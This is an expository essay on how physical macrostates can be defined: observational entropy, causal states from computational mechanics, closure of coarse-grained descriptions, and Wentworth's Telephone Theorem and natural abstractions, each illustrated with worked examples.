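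Von Neumann's explanation is that the observer "cannot find out (measure) everything which is measurable in principle" (quoted in Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, *Macroscopic states and operations*, 2025). In the same sentence he says that the observer does not know everything. He treats the two remarks as equivalent, but only the one about measuring concerns physical channels. He also proved that his second quantity, the macroscopic entropy, tends to grow, but physicists largely neglected it in favour of the better-known von Neumann entropy. According to *On the generic increase of observational entropy in isolated systems* (2024), the macroscopic entropy typically reaches its maximum whatever the initial state.

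Šafránek, Aguirre and colleagues (2020), in *A brief introduction to observational entropy*, review the modern generalization. The formula is

S = Σ pᵢ (log Vᵢ − log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and Vᵢ is the number of microstates in that outcome's cell. To derive it, suppose the measurement can't distinguish the microstates within a cell, and divide the outcome's probability equally among them. Each gets pᵢ/Vᵢ, and the ordinary entropy of the resulting distribution is S. The formula has two parts. The average of −log pᵢ is the uncertainty about which macrostate the measurement will find, and the average of log Vᵢ is Boltzmann's entropy, the uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Quantum stochastic thermodynamics of macroscopic systems* (2026) makes the same division and bases a theory of large quantum systems on it, because the sum responds both to a spread over more macrostates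 and to a move into bigger ones.

Suppose a system has eight microstates and its state is spread evenly over two of them. A complete measurement distinguishes all eight microstates. Two of its outcomes each have probability one half, so the observational entropy is 1 bit. A coarser measurement only distinguishes one block of four microstates from the other four. If both occupied microstates are in the same block, the outcome is certain but is consistent with four microstates, so the entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If each block contains one occupied microstate, each outcome has probability one half and is consistent with four microstates, so the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight microstates.

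Observational entropy can rise in a closed system. A state spread evenly over all four microstates of one block has a fine-grained entropy, the kind a complete measurement would give, of 2 bits. Its observational entropy under the coarse measurement is also 2 bits. If the laws of motion then permute the microstates so that two of the four end up in the other block, the fine-grained entropy stays at 2 bits, because invertible laws preserve it, but the observational entropy rises to 3 bits. The Bayesian observer in Shalizi's argument could never record such an increase, because the argument used fine-grained entropy for that observer.

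Bai and colleagues give a short general proof that observational entropy can't fall below its starting value if it initially equals fine-grained entropy and fine-grained entropy stays constant. This follows because observational entropy is never less than fine-grained entropy. The proof doesn't show that observational entropy rises at every step. In the example, another permutation could bring all four microstates back into one block and return the entropy to 2 bits. The proof also applies only to starting states where the two entropies are equal. The state with one occupied microstate in each block begins at 3 bits of observational entropy and can only stay there or fall.

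Observational entropy fits the channel-relative view in another respect. Šafránek and colleagues interpret it as the uncertainty an observer would have on making the measurement, so nobody has to make it. Further measurements can lower the entropy but never raise it. In quantum mechanics their order matters, because an early measurement may destroy information that a later one would have picked up. The entropy is then relative to a sequence of interactions, so two laboratories could assign different entropies to the same state if they used the same instruments in a different order.

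Classical macrostates do not carry over automatically to quantum mechanics. A classical macrostate is a set of microstates, one of which is the actual one, whereas a quantum cell is a family of states closed under superposition, with Vᵢ counting how many of them a perfect measurement could tell apart. A quantum state can also be spread over several cells at once. According to Shenker and Hemmo's *Maxwell's Demon in Quantum Mechanics* (2020), a quantum measurement, on the standard theory, usually leaves the system in a completely known state, so the ignorance that defines a classical macrostate survives only in special circumstances. Gömöri and colleagues' sets and maps are therefore a classical theory, and observational entropy is more a related quantity than a translation of it.

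Observational entropy does handle noise better. For a noisy instrument, Vᵢ becomes the sum, over all microstates, of the probability that each produces outcome i. For the thermometer that reads cold half the time when the gas is in s3, the volume for cold is 1 + 1 + ½, or 2.5. If the gas is certainly in s1, its observational entropy is log₂ 2.5, about 1.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for the clean thermometer and 2 bits for no thermometer. The noisy thermometer is worthless under the strict definition of a macrostate, but by this measure it is only somewhat worse than the clean one.

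Nagasawa and colleagues connect the strict and the graded treatments. They prove that, once a prior is chosen, every noisy measurement has a unique sharpest noiseless version that can be obtained by processing its outcomes. For a classical instrument, this gives the same partition as the test by connectedness. Any two readings that the same microstate can produce must merge, so the noisy thermometer's cold and hot readings become one. They define a state's observational deficit as the amount by which it falls short of being recoverable from the outcomes, and they call the state macroscopic if the deficit is zero.

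The formula divides each outcome's probability equally within a cell, and their prior generalizes this step. The instrument does not require the division to be equal. *Thermodynamics Reconstructed from Information Theory* (2025) lists the classical ingredients separately: a space of states, a map from states to observations, and a reference measure that assigns the cells their volumes. A measurement channel can supply the map, but not the reference measure or the probabilities of the outcomes.

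The map also has to suit the purpose. According to *First and Second Law of Quantum Thermodynamics* (2020), observational entropy matches thermodynamic entropy only for the right coarse-graining. *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) uses three coarse-grainings. For a small system in contact with a heat bath, it distinguishes the system's states and ranges of the bath's energy. For heat spreading through a material, it uses the energy at each place, and for an isolated system driven from outside, it uses the total energy. These are not interchangeable, because when the hot end of an isolated metal bar warms the cold end, the total energy stays the same, so an entropy based on total energy alone does not change.

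## Once the measurements are fixed, what do the system's dynamics settle?

A measurement channel sorts a system's microstates into cells, but the cells need not follow any law of their own. In a paper begun in 2000 and published in *Foundations of Physics* in 2024, Shalizi and Moore start with these cells and use the system's dynamics to correct them. Their method comes from computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989. Researchers use it to find the smallest model that captures every predictive pattern in a series of observations.

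### From readings to causal states

Shalizi and Moore consider a system whose microstate changes in discrete time steps, either by a fixed rule or partly by chance. The microstates are Markovian, meaning that the probabilities for the next one depend only on the current one. A channel is a function f that assigns a reading to each microstate. Shalizi and Moore call the choice of f subjective, but a physical device such as a safety valve can supply f just as a physicist can. They treat the readings as exact because noise would complicate the mathematics without adding much insight. As the system changes, the channel produces a series of readings that they call the observed process, which may not be Markovian even though the microstates are.

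A series of readings can narrow down the microstate further than a single reading can. Suppose the channel gives x at one step and y at the next. If F_x and F_y are the cells for x and y, and T is the rule of motion, the microstate is now in both F_y and T(F_x), the set that F_x has moved to. Each further reading can shrink this overlap again.

Many histories of readings differ in ways that don't matter for what follows. Shalizi and Moore count two histories h and h′ as equivalent if

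P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible sequence of future readings. The theory takes these probabilities as given. A causal state consists of a history and all the histories equivalent to it. Under deterministic and invertible laws, such as those of classical mechanics, each microstate has exactly one past. It therefore has one history of readings and belongs to one causal state, so the causal states partition the microstates too. Shalizi and Moore propose the cells of this new partition as the system's macrostates.

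### A cycle of four microstates

Suppose a system has four microstates and cycles through them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. Channel f reports A for 0 and 1, and B for 2 and 3. Channel g reports only whether the number is even or odd.

| Microstate | Reading of f | Last two readings of f | Reading of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B, A | even |
| 1 | A | A, A | odd |
| 2 | B | A, B | even |
| 3 | B | B, B | odd |

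Channel f produces the series A, A, B, B and then repeats. A single A could come from microstate 0 or 1, which have different futures because the next reading is A from 0 but B from 1. The previous reading resolves this, since each pair of consecutive readings identifies one microstate. No two microstates have the same future, so f has four causal states. If the system is equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle, specifying the causal state takes 2 bits, while a single reading supplies only 1.

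The definition compares whole futures because comparing only the next reading would not be enough. Microstates 0 and 3 both lead to A on the next step, while 1 and 2 both lead to B, so two groups are enough to predict the next reading. But these groups aren't Markovian. The system leaves the group {0, 3} from 0 but stays in it from 3, so someone who knew only the current group couldn't predict the next one without remembering more.

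Channel g alternates between even and odd forever. Its latest reading determines all the later ones, so it has two causal states, and specifying one takes 1 bit.

The causal states of f are finer than those of g, even though the partitions that the channels start from are incomparable. Each channel supplies one bit per reading, and neither reading determines the other. But the last two readings of f determine the parity, which is odd if they match and even if they differ. No history of g, however long, determines whether f would read A or B.

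This asymmetry comes entirely from the dynamics. If the microstates followed the order 0, 2, 1, 3 instead, f would alternate between A and B, while g would output even, even, odd, odd. The numbers of causal states would then be reversed, with two for f and four for g.

An observer who has just connected channel f has no earlier readings, and after one reading still can't tell which of two microstates the system is in. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies computational mechanics to rows of magnetic atoms, calls such temporary conditions transient causal states. The system passes through them only once but keeps returning to recurrent causal states, such as the four for f.

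### Why no other summary does better

A summary of past readings can't carry more information about future readings than the whole past does. Causal states carry just as much, because all the histories in a causal state give the same forecast. In the example, the full history of f and its causal state each carry 2 bits about the future.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, prove a general version of the result that no coarser summary predicts as well. If a summary merges two histories with different forecasts, it can only forecast their average, which always loses information. For example, "A, A" and "B, A" each predict f's next reading with certainty, but merging them makes the forecast fifty-fifty. A best predictor can therefore merge only histories with identical forecasts. The causal states merge all of those, so every other best predictor makes the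 same distinctions plus some that don't improve the forecast.

Causal states therefore have the smallest entropy of any best predictor, because a variable can't have more entropy than one that determines it. Shalizi and Moore call this minimum the statistical complexity of the process. It is 2 bits for f and 1 bit for g. Minimizing this entropy is compatible with Jaynes's rule of maximizing entropy, because his entropy measures how few assumptions are built into a probability distribution, while statistical complexity measures how much information a predictor must store.

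The causal states are also unique, except for histories with a total probability of zero, such as that of a fair coin that has always landed heads. The readings can't determine how to classify such histories, but they almost surely never occur.

Finally, causal states are Markovian even when the readings are not. Two histories in the same causal state give the same probabilities for all future readings. If the same reading comes next in both, the extended histories still give the same probabilities for everything after it, so they lead to the same new causal state. The probabilities of the next causal state therefore depend only on the present one.

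These proofs don't establish that "causal" states capture cause and effect. Rosas and colleagues point out that we can use causal states to predict what an intervention would do only if we observe the whole system, or if the measured probabilities would stay the same under the intervention. A falling barometer, for example, helps us predict a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one.

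### Four relations between readings and causal states

Shalizi and Moore distinguish four ways the causal partition can relate to the channel's partition. In one, the two coincide, as they do for channel g. Their physical example is an ideal gas near equilibrium, observed through its pressure, volume and temperature. Past values of these variables don't improve predictions based on the present ones. When the partitions coincide, the statistical complexity equals the information the readings carry about the microstate.

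The causal partition may instead be finer, as it is for channel f. An iron bar's response to a given magnetic field depends on which fields it was in before, an effect called hysteresis. A physicist can predict the response from either a record of past fields or a measurement of the bar's present magnetization, and both give the same prediction.

Shalizi and Moore prove that some extra variable can always replace the history in this way. For channel f, the variable could be parity, because A or B together with odd or even identifies the microstate. It could also be one that separates {0, 3} from {1, 2}. Either supplies exactly the missing bit. But the proof doesn't guarantee that any instrument can measure such a variable. If none can, we can still get the causal states from a record of past readings.

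The coupling behind f does not distinguish microstate 0 from microstate 1 at any single moment. To tell them apart, a device needs either a second channel or a memory that holds one earlier reading. The channel-relative view therefore needs to be amended so that macrostates depend on the memory as well as the coupling. This doesn't make macrostates depend on minds, because a memory is a physical part of the device, just as a valve is.

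A macrostate can make a material's history irrelevant even in glass and spin glasses, whose memory effects seem endless. Ordinary glass is brittle under a sudden blow but flows, in effect, under stresses that last long enough. In a spin glass, a material whose atomic magnets pull on one another in conflicting ways, the response to an oscillating field varies across sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency. Shalizi and Moore explain that such a material can settle for a while in a great many arrangements, separated by energy barriers of very different heights. Their macrovariables are the probabilities of finding the material in each arrangement it can reach. Given these probabilities, the history no longer matters. But there are so many of these variables that the macrostate is far from the short summary that pressure and temperature provide.

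The causal partition can also be coarser than the readings. In a nematic liquid crystal, the material in many displays, rod-shaped molecules line up along a common direction, and turning a rod end over end makes no physical difference. If an instrument reported an arrow instead of a line, chance would decide which way the arrow pointed, and merging opposite arrows would lose no predictive power. The same can happen when we measure the pressure and internal energy of a litre of ideal gas once a year. By the next measurement, the motion has scrambled the gas so much that the old values don't help predict the new ones. Every history gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state, and its cell contains all the microstates.

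Shalizi and Moore give no example of the remaining case, in which neither partition refines the other. Suppose channel f also reports the result of a fair coin that the system tosses at every step. A single reading then records the coin but does not separate 0 from 1, while the causal states separate 0 from 1 but ignore the coin.

### Is it the "unique maximal partition"?

Shalizi and Moore's abstract describes the macrostates as the "unique maximal partition" that is both consistent with our observations and Markovian. Taken literally, this doesn't pick out the causal states. If "maximal" means finest, the maximal partition always gives each microstate its own cell, since microstates are Markovian by assumption. If it means coarsest, the maximal partition might seem to be the trivial one, which puts everything in one cell and is Markovian because the system is certain to stay in that cell.

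The paper's introduction gives a more specific criterion, the coarsest Markovian refinement of the observed partition. This excludes the trivial partition in most cases, because a refinement has to preserve every distinction in the readings. But it also excludes the causal states of the liquid crystal and of the gas measured once a year, because both are coarser than the readings. Successive yearly readings of the gas are independent, so they already form a Markovian series. The coarsest Markovian refinement is therefore the observed partition itself, whereas the gas has only one causal state.

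The theorems instead support describing causal states as the coarsest summary of past readings that loses no information about future ones. The trivial partition fails this standard for channel f because it keeps none of the 2 bits of information that past readings provide about future ones. It meets the standard for the yearly gas because there is no such information to lose. The causal states are Markovian, but that property is not enough to identify them.

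If someone reads a gas's pressure gauge only once a year, the gas still has pressure macrostates in Gömöri and colleagues' sense, because the gauge registers the pressure. But it has only the trivial macrostate in the corrected sense, because the yearly readings follow no pattern worth modelling.

### The argon calculation

Shalizi and Moore compare levels of description by their predictive efficiency, which they define as the fraction of a state's information that bears on its future. Their example is again the cubic centimetre of argon, whose internal energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits. Random fluctuations create 4.4 bits of new uncertainty over a millisecond, so the present energy carries 33.3 − 4.4 = 28.9 bits of information about the energy a millisecond later. The energy's predictive efficiency is therefore 28.9 / 33.3, or 0.87.

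The microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits to specify, and an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits of new uncertainty arise over a step of one nanosecond, so its efficiency is 0.5. By this measure, the energy is a better predictor of its own future than the microstate is of its own, even though the energy is only a function of the microstate.

The microstate's figure uses a time step a million times shorter than the energy's, which favours the microstate. If both used a nanosecond, the energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and if both used a millisecond, the microstate's would be almost 0. The energy therefore has the higher efficiency at either step, but the size of the gap depends on the step, and at yearly intervals it would vanish because neither variable would predict anything. A physical channel can set the time step, since a thermometer takes a certain time to respond, but nothing in the argon singles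 out a millisecond.

The efficiency also depends on how finely we divide the energy scale. Halving the width of the divisions would add about one bit to both the 33.3 and the 4.4. The difference would stay at about 28.9, so the efficiency would drop to 0.84.

By Shalizi and Moore's definition, one set of variables emerges from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and predicts its own future more efficiently. In this sense, thermodynamics emerges from molecular motion, and generally from fluid dynamics too. Coarse-graining can also lower efficiency, which Crutchfield calls "submergence". Suppose a system combines the four-state cycle with a coin that turns over at each step with probability one quarter. The position in the cycle takes 2 bits and is perfectly predictable. The coin takes 1 bit, of which only 0.19 carries over to the next step. Together, 2.19 of the 3 bits carry over,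 so the efficiency is 0.73. Keeping only the position raises it to 1, and keeping only the coin lowers it to 0.19.

### When is a coarse description self-contained?

Causal states make the best use of a channel's own past readings, but the molecules may hold further information about what the channel will report next. Rosas and colleagues compare the two. They write X for the microscopic process and Z for a coarse-grained one, such as a series of readings. They call Z informationally closed if

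I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information. Complete knowledge of the microscopic past would then not improve forecasts of Z at all. They also group microscopic histories that give the same forecasts for Z, and call Z causally closed if these groups match Z's own causal states one to one. Their first theorem is that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

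For a Markovian system with states a, b and c, and a channel that merges a and b, closure holds if a and b have the same probability of moving to c. When these probabilities differ, the results can be complicated. The example below adapts one of Rosas and colleagues' counterexamples.

The system moves from state a to b or c with equal probability. When it is in b, it moves to a half the time and otherwise stays in b or moves to c with equal probability. When it is in c, it moves to a a quarter of the time and otherwise stays in c. The channel reads A for a, and B for b or c. After an A followed by one B, the system is equally likely to be in b or c, and the chance that the next reading is A is 0.375. The system can't go from c to b, so each further B makes c more likely. The chance of A falls to 0.30, then to about 0.27, and approaches 0.25 without reaching it. Each additional B therefore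 changes the forecast, so the channel has infinitely many causal states even though it has only two readings. An observer who could register a, b and c directly would need only three causal states.

This contradicts a remark by Shalizi and Moore that the causal states of a coarse measurement can't be finer than the states of a more detailed, Markovian one. The remark holds if each detailed state has only one possible past. In the example, the system can be in c after one B or after ten, so c doesn't belong to a single causal state. When a system moves partly by chance, its causal states always partition the histories of readings but may not partition the system's own states.

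Rosas and colleagues prove that if a description is closed and each reading depends only on the present microstate, then the causal states of the readings are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the whole system. They call this property computational closure. Someone with a correct microscopic model can then get the correct large-scale model by merging states. A description can be computationally closed without being closed, so computational closure is the weaker condition.

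Both channels into the four-state cycle are closed, but only g gives a higher-level description. Its causal states merge the system's four states into two. The causal states of f are the same four states, even though each reading of f leaves out half of the information about the microstate. How much a single reading omits is therefore a poor guide to how abstract a description is.

The Ehrenfest model, a standard model of diffusion, shows closure in a system closer to a gas. Molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one molecule at random and, with a fixed probability, moves it to the other chamber. With 40 molecules there are about a trillion microstates, but only 41 possible values for the number on the left. If 30 are on the left, the chance of picking one of them is three quarters, whichever 30 they are. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the count is closed,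 whatever the starting distribution. Choosing which molecules are on the left, as well as how many, gives no further control over the count's future.

### Several closed levels at once

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, explains many such cases by symmetry. A symmetry here is a rearrangement of the microstates that leaves every transition probability unchanged, such as swapping two molecules in the Ehrenfest model. If a set of these rearrangements forms a group, meaning that combining or reversing them never leaves the set, then treating each set of microstates they connect as one macrostate gives a closed description. This works because microstates related by a symmetry have futures related in the same way, and the coarse description doesn't distinguish those futures. Rosas notes that any partition of a finite set arises from some group of rearrangements,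 so only the requirement that the rearrangements preserve the transition probabilities rules out any partitions.

Smaller groups of rearrangements give finer levels. Suppose half the molecules in the Ehrenfest model are Jaynes's argon A1 and half are A2, and the two kinds move identically. The total number of molecules on the left is closed, and so is the pair of separate counts for A1 and A2. The dynamics support both levels, but nothing registers the finer one unless something like a Whifnium piston is present.

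Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that store patterns and recover them from partial or distorted versions. The networks had 20 × 20 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Some summaries were based on these symmetries, such as which letter the network was retrieving regardless of its orientation. These summaries predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random summaries with the same number of values did.

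The same paper adds that an observer can track the coarse level from coarse readings alone if the measuring instrument respects the symmetry of the motion. In the Ehrenfest model, this means the instrument must have the same error rate for every molecule. Updating exact probabilities for the microstates of 40 molecules would take a supercomputer about fourteen days per step, and for 50 molecules about forty thousand years. Updating probabilities for the count would take a few femtoseconds. This shortcut discards some information, because the full set of noisy readings reveals more about the count than their sum does.

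Closure alone doesn't identify the macrostates that interest physicists. A variable that has the same value however the system starts is closed. So is pure noise that affects nothing else, since knowing the microstate wouldn't help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues therefore sort closed levels by their causal states, and classify both of these as trivial because each has only one. But a closed variable can have more than one causal state and still be nearly impossible to measure. One of their examples is a ring of cells, each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number among itself and its two neighbours are on now. The number of cells that are on keeps changing, but whether it is odd or even never does. This parity is closed, and it isn't trivial, because it can be odd or even depending on the starting pattern and so has two causal states. Yet if all patterns are equally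 likely, measuring every cell but one gives no information about the parity.

The dynamics also leave some facts about macrostates unexplained. Shalizi and Moore say that nobody knows why temperature is a good variable for almost every material, while the direction of the molecules in a liquid crystal is useful only for liquid crystals. They suggest that many good variables, such as energy, are sums over the parts of a system because such sums become statistically regular in large systems if the parts are nearly independent. This regularity makes them good candidates for measurement. Other sums may be just as regular at any one time but go unnoticed because they follow no Markovian law.

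Later work distinguishes predicting a system well from fully explaining its mechanism. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats causal states as a special case of a wider mathematical scheme. Strict emergence in that scheme requires a map from the microscopic mechanism to a macroscopic one, and finding the causal states doesn't guarantee that such a map exists. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, finds it unclear how the various kinds of closure relate to the older idea that emergence means novelty.

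### Causal states at each place and time

The causal states described so far belong to a whole system, and finding them is seldom practical for a fluid or a magnet. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (2018) explains that the basic method treats the entire spatial pattern at each moment as a single symbol. A row of 100 cells, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so no experiment could gather enough histories to compare them.

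Shalizi's doctoral thesis, *Causal Architecture, Complexity, and Self-Organization in Time Series and Cellular Automata*, develops a local version of causal states. Influences in such systems spread at a limited speed, so each point in space and time has a past light cone, containing the earlier events that could have affected it, and a future light cone, containing the later events it could affect. *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States* (2020) defines these states in the same form as before. Two past light cones are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for the contents of the future light cone, and a local causal state is a class of equivalent past cones. Local causal states are again the smallest summary that predicts as well as possible. In 2003, Shalizi extended the main results to random processes on arbitrary networks.

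Labelling every point in a pattern with its local causal state produces a map of predictive differences. *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) reports that such maps, computed with approximate methods for complex fluid flows, showed coherent structures that agreed well with those found by specialized geometric methods. The researchers didn't have to tell the algorithm what such structures look like, but they still chose which field to measure.

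Local causal states may also explain why matter in equilibrium follows a Gibbs distribution, the exponential pattern that Boltzmann and Gibbs found. Shalizi and Moore report that these states generally form a Markov random field, in which each point is statistically independent of all distant points given the values at its neighbours. They knew of no counterexample, but left open whether this always holds. A Markov random field follows a Gibbs distribution when every pattern has positive probability.

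If local causal states always form a Markov random field, that would explain why Gibbs distributions turn up far from equilibrium, for example among the vortex lines of a turbulent fluid. Shalizi and Moore take the vortex lines' Gibbs distribution as a sign that these lines are the fluid's local causal states. They add that when a description doesn't follow a Gibbs distribution, a better description must exist. But whether local causal states always form a Markov random field is an open question. If they don't, a description without a Gibbs distribution might already be the best one available.

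## Can distance take the place of a measuring device?

Every account of macrostates so far begins with something that does the registering, such as a thermometer, a piston or Shalizi and Moore's function f. Wentworth begins with distance instead, since his summaries keep whatever matters far away. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a 2021 talk at the Topos Institute, he turns this idea into a definition. A function f(X) summarises a chunk X of the world if

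P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every Y far from X. Someone standing across the room from a spinning gear can learn how fast it turns, but the rattling of its individual atoms makes no predictable difference over there.

The definition does not refer to an observer. Wentworth has compared information at a distance to the conservation of energy, which holds even in parts of the universe that nobody will ever see. If he is right, interactions in the world determine the partition, and anything far enough away is limited to it.

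### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's main result appears in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. His physical example is a toaster whose temperature we try to measure from the air some distance away. Physical influences travel through neighbouring places, so whatever passes from the toaster to the thermometer has to cross every layer of air between them. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. The layers can also be moments in time, since a complete snapshot of a gas separates its past from its future.

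Call the toaster M₀ and the layers M₁, M₂ and so on. The proof has four steps:

1. Layer n + 1 depends on the toaster only through layer n, so I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ). Passing a message on can't add information about its source.
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero. If it starts out finite and never rises, it must approach some limit.
3. Close to that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing. The loss equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which is what layer n would still reveal about the toaster to someone who already knew layer n + 1.
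4. If the loss is exactly zero, P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for any two layer states that can occur together. Adding the nearer layer to the farther one doesn't change the probabilities, and adding the farther to the nearer never does.

If fₙ(Mₙ) denotes the probabilities of the toaster's possible states given layer n, the last step becomes fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), which Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. The layers can still differ. Air farther from the toaster is cooler, for example, but this difference is predictable, so we can correct for it. Only the probabilities have to match, and they contain all the information either layer contains about the toaster.

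Suppose the whispered message is a number, one or two, followed by a word, "dish" or "fish", with all four combinations equally likely. The players always hear the number correctly but mishear the word one time in ten. The original message contains 2 bits. After one whisper, 1.53 bits of information about it remain; after five, 1.08; and after twenty, 1.0001. By then the number is intact but almost all information about the word is lost, even though each player hears it fairly well.

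For a gas in a closed box, Wentworth takes the layers to be successive snapshots. He argues that collisions scramble nearly everything about the molecules except conserved quantities. He therefore summarizes an ideal gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules, without mentioning a thermometer.

### Two strings from every string

Information can also survive when no two layers agree exactly. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece and throws the first away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error with variance σ².

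Layer n contains 2ⁿ strings. Its average length differs from the previous layer's average by the mean of 2ⁿ independent errors, which has a variance of σ²/2ⁿ. Over all the layers, the variance of the average adds up to

σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

As layers are added, the variance of a layer's average rises towards σ², the variance of a single noisy copy, but never exceeds it. If σ is 1 millimetre, the average of the 1,024 strings in the tenth layer has a typical error of just under 1 millimetre. With only one copy per generation, the typical error would be 3.2 millimetres after ten generations and would keep growing.

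The constraint here is the average, which typically differs by about 0.02 millimetres between the tenth and eleventh layers, and the gap shrinks with every layer. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that holds only in the limit involves averaging out independent errors like this, but has not proved it.

The example also shows that distance can't fully replace a measuring device, because the information is in the layer as a whole. A single string from the tenth layer is the result of ten successive rounds of copying and has the full error of 3.2 millimetres. Reducing the error to 1 millimetre takes a device that measures all 1,024 strings and averages them. Similarly, the theorem is about a complete shell of air around the toaster, while a thermometer touches only a small patch of it.

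### How much does the theorem prove?

In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, the alignment researcher Leon Lang gives a summary he calls uncharitable, describing the mathematics as "pretty tautological". He finds two claims in it. The first is that keeping P(M₀ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is true by definition. The second is that we can't keep losing information forever, so these probabilities eventually settle down. Lang thinks Wentworth wants f to be something like a pressure or an average, and he doesn't know how to find such quantities in general. He adds that the proof assumes the information stops falling at some layer, when it might instead approach its limit without ever reaching it, as it does with the strings.

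Lang later helped to close that last gap. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) prove that fₙ(Mₙ) converges even when no two layers agree exactly. The other objection stands, because their f is still the whole set of probabilities P(M₀ | Mₙ). In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they point out that nothing in the theorem makes this set small or easy to interpret. The theorem also holds for a chain that passes on every detail. Wentworth had cited it as a reason to expect short summaries, but he later conceded that this step relied on intuitions from physics.

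Lang also notes that the theorem keeps one end of the chain fixed. It describes what a distant layer has to retain to predict the toaster. An abstraction of the toaster should instead retain whatever helps to predict many different distant things, and the proof doesn't cover that.

Another problem is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard a message is to decode. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so nothing is lost by the theorem's standard, even though no feasible device could recover the original. A real measurement channel, by contrast, transmits only what the device can respond to.

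### Wentworth's simulations

Experiments are needed to find out whether the summaries are small in practice. In 2021 Wentworth simulated a network of about 50,000 variables laid out on a flat surface, each a randomly weighted sum of nearby variables plus noise. He set the weights at a critical level. If they were weaker, noise would wipe out all information over a distance, and if they were stronger, a single pattern would dominate the whole network.

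Wentworth then picked three separate patches of roughly 110 variables each and asked how many numbers from one patch were enough to predict another. In a linear network like this, the answer is the number of nonzero singular values of the covariance between the patches. Each singular value gives the strength of one independent pattern that links them. The slides of his Topos Institute talk list the largest five as roughly 599,000, 122, 0.19, 0.001 and 0.0002. He attributed the smallest values to rounding error and concluded that three numbers were probably enough and that at most seven were needed.

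The first and third patches gave a similar result, a summary of probably three numbers and at most eight. Two of the three numbers were nearly the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a patch put more variables on its boundary but did not change the size of the summary.

This is some evidence that receivers in different places need almost the same summary. But it comes from a linear network, and the singular values measure how strongly a pattern varies, not how many bits it carries. A faint pattern can carry many bits to a receiver with little noise.

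The second test, from Wentworth's (2023) *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, uses gravity. Wentworth placed 500 particles at random in a cube and 450 in another cube, shifted by two side lengths along each axis. He then examined how the gravitational potential at the second group depends on the positions of the first, which take 1,500 numbers to specify. If the cubes were very far apart, the three coordinates of the first group's centre of mass would be enough. At this distance, the singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a precision of about 14 percent, and it took about 120 to reach the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

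The size of the summary therefore depends on the instrument as well as the distance. A crude gravity meter in the second cube distinguishes only a few features of the first cube, while a precise one in the same place distinguishes many more. Distance limits what both meters can register, but it doesn't determine which of their partitions to use.

Neither method handles chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. Wentworth thinks chaos is probably responsible for much of the good abstraction in the real world, including the macroscopic variables of an ideal gas. The appendix by Chan and colleagues quotes his account of two other experiments, which he had not written up. An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, basically failed. A more limited attempt on an image-generating neural network went quite well.

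### Which direction, and how far?

The Telephone Theorem requires a sequence of blankets but no observer. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. In most directions there would be no signal. Wentworth agrees that blankets drawn along one beam can give a different abstraction from blankets drawn along the other.

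Direction now partly replaces the measuring device. Which beam a television stands in is a physical fact, so the abstraction is relative to a place and not to anyone's beliefs. But place alone isn't enough, because a cow in the first beam, at the same distance and in the same direction from the house as the television, doesn't register *The Simpsons*.

How far away counts as far is also unsettled. Filan observes that the nested blankets can be closely or loosely packed, and Wentworth agrees that the theorem concerns only the limit and contains no measure of distance. Chan and colleagues argue against looking for abstractions in the limit. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise has made it undetectable in another galaxy, and it will certainly be irrelevant by the heat death of the universe. Requiring literally infinite distance would exclude most of the concepts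 that Wentworth wants to explain.

We can recover the gear's speed by choosing a finite distance, but nothing about the gear determines whether that distance should be a few feet or a few light years. Other systems that interact with the gear, such as the machine it drives, could set the distance, but then the abstraction would again depend on a particular coupling. The same difficulty arose with the time step in the argon calculation.

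### Information stored in many places

Wentworth's next version does not require choosing a direction. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he starts from the fact that we can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of its metal. Information available in many places is also useful in many places, and in his view this redundancy makes an abstraction good.

To find the redundant information in a set of variables, he erases one variable and draws a new value for it from its probability distribution given all the others. He repeats this many times with different variables. Any information that survives must be present in more than one variable.

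Suppose the variables are a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, we can erase either one and restore it from the other as often as we like. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redrawn value has a one in ten chance of not matching the other variable, and after twenty draws almost nothing is left of the original toss. In the gear, a redrawn patch has to turn with the rest of the metal, so the speed survives but the patch's exact vibrations are lost.

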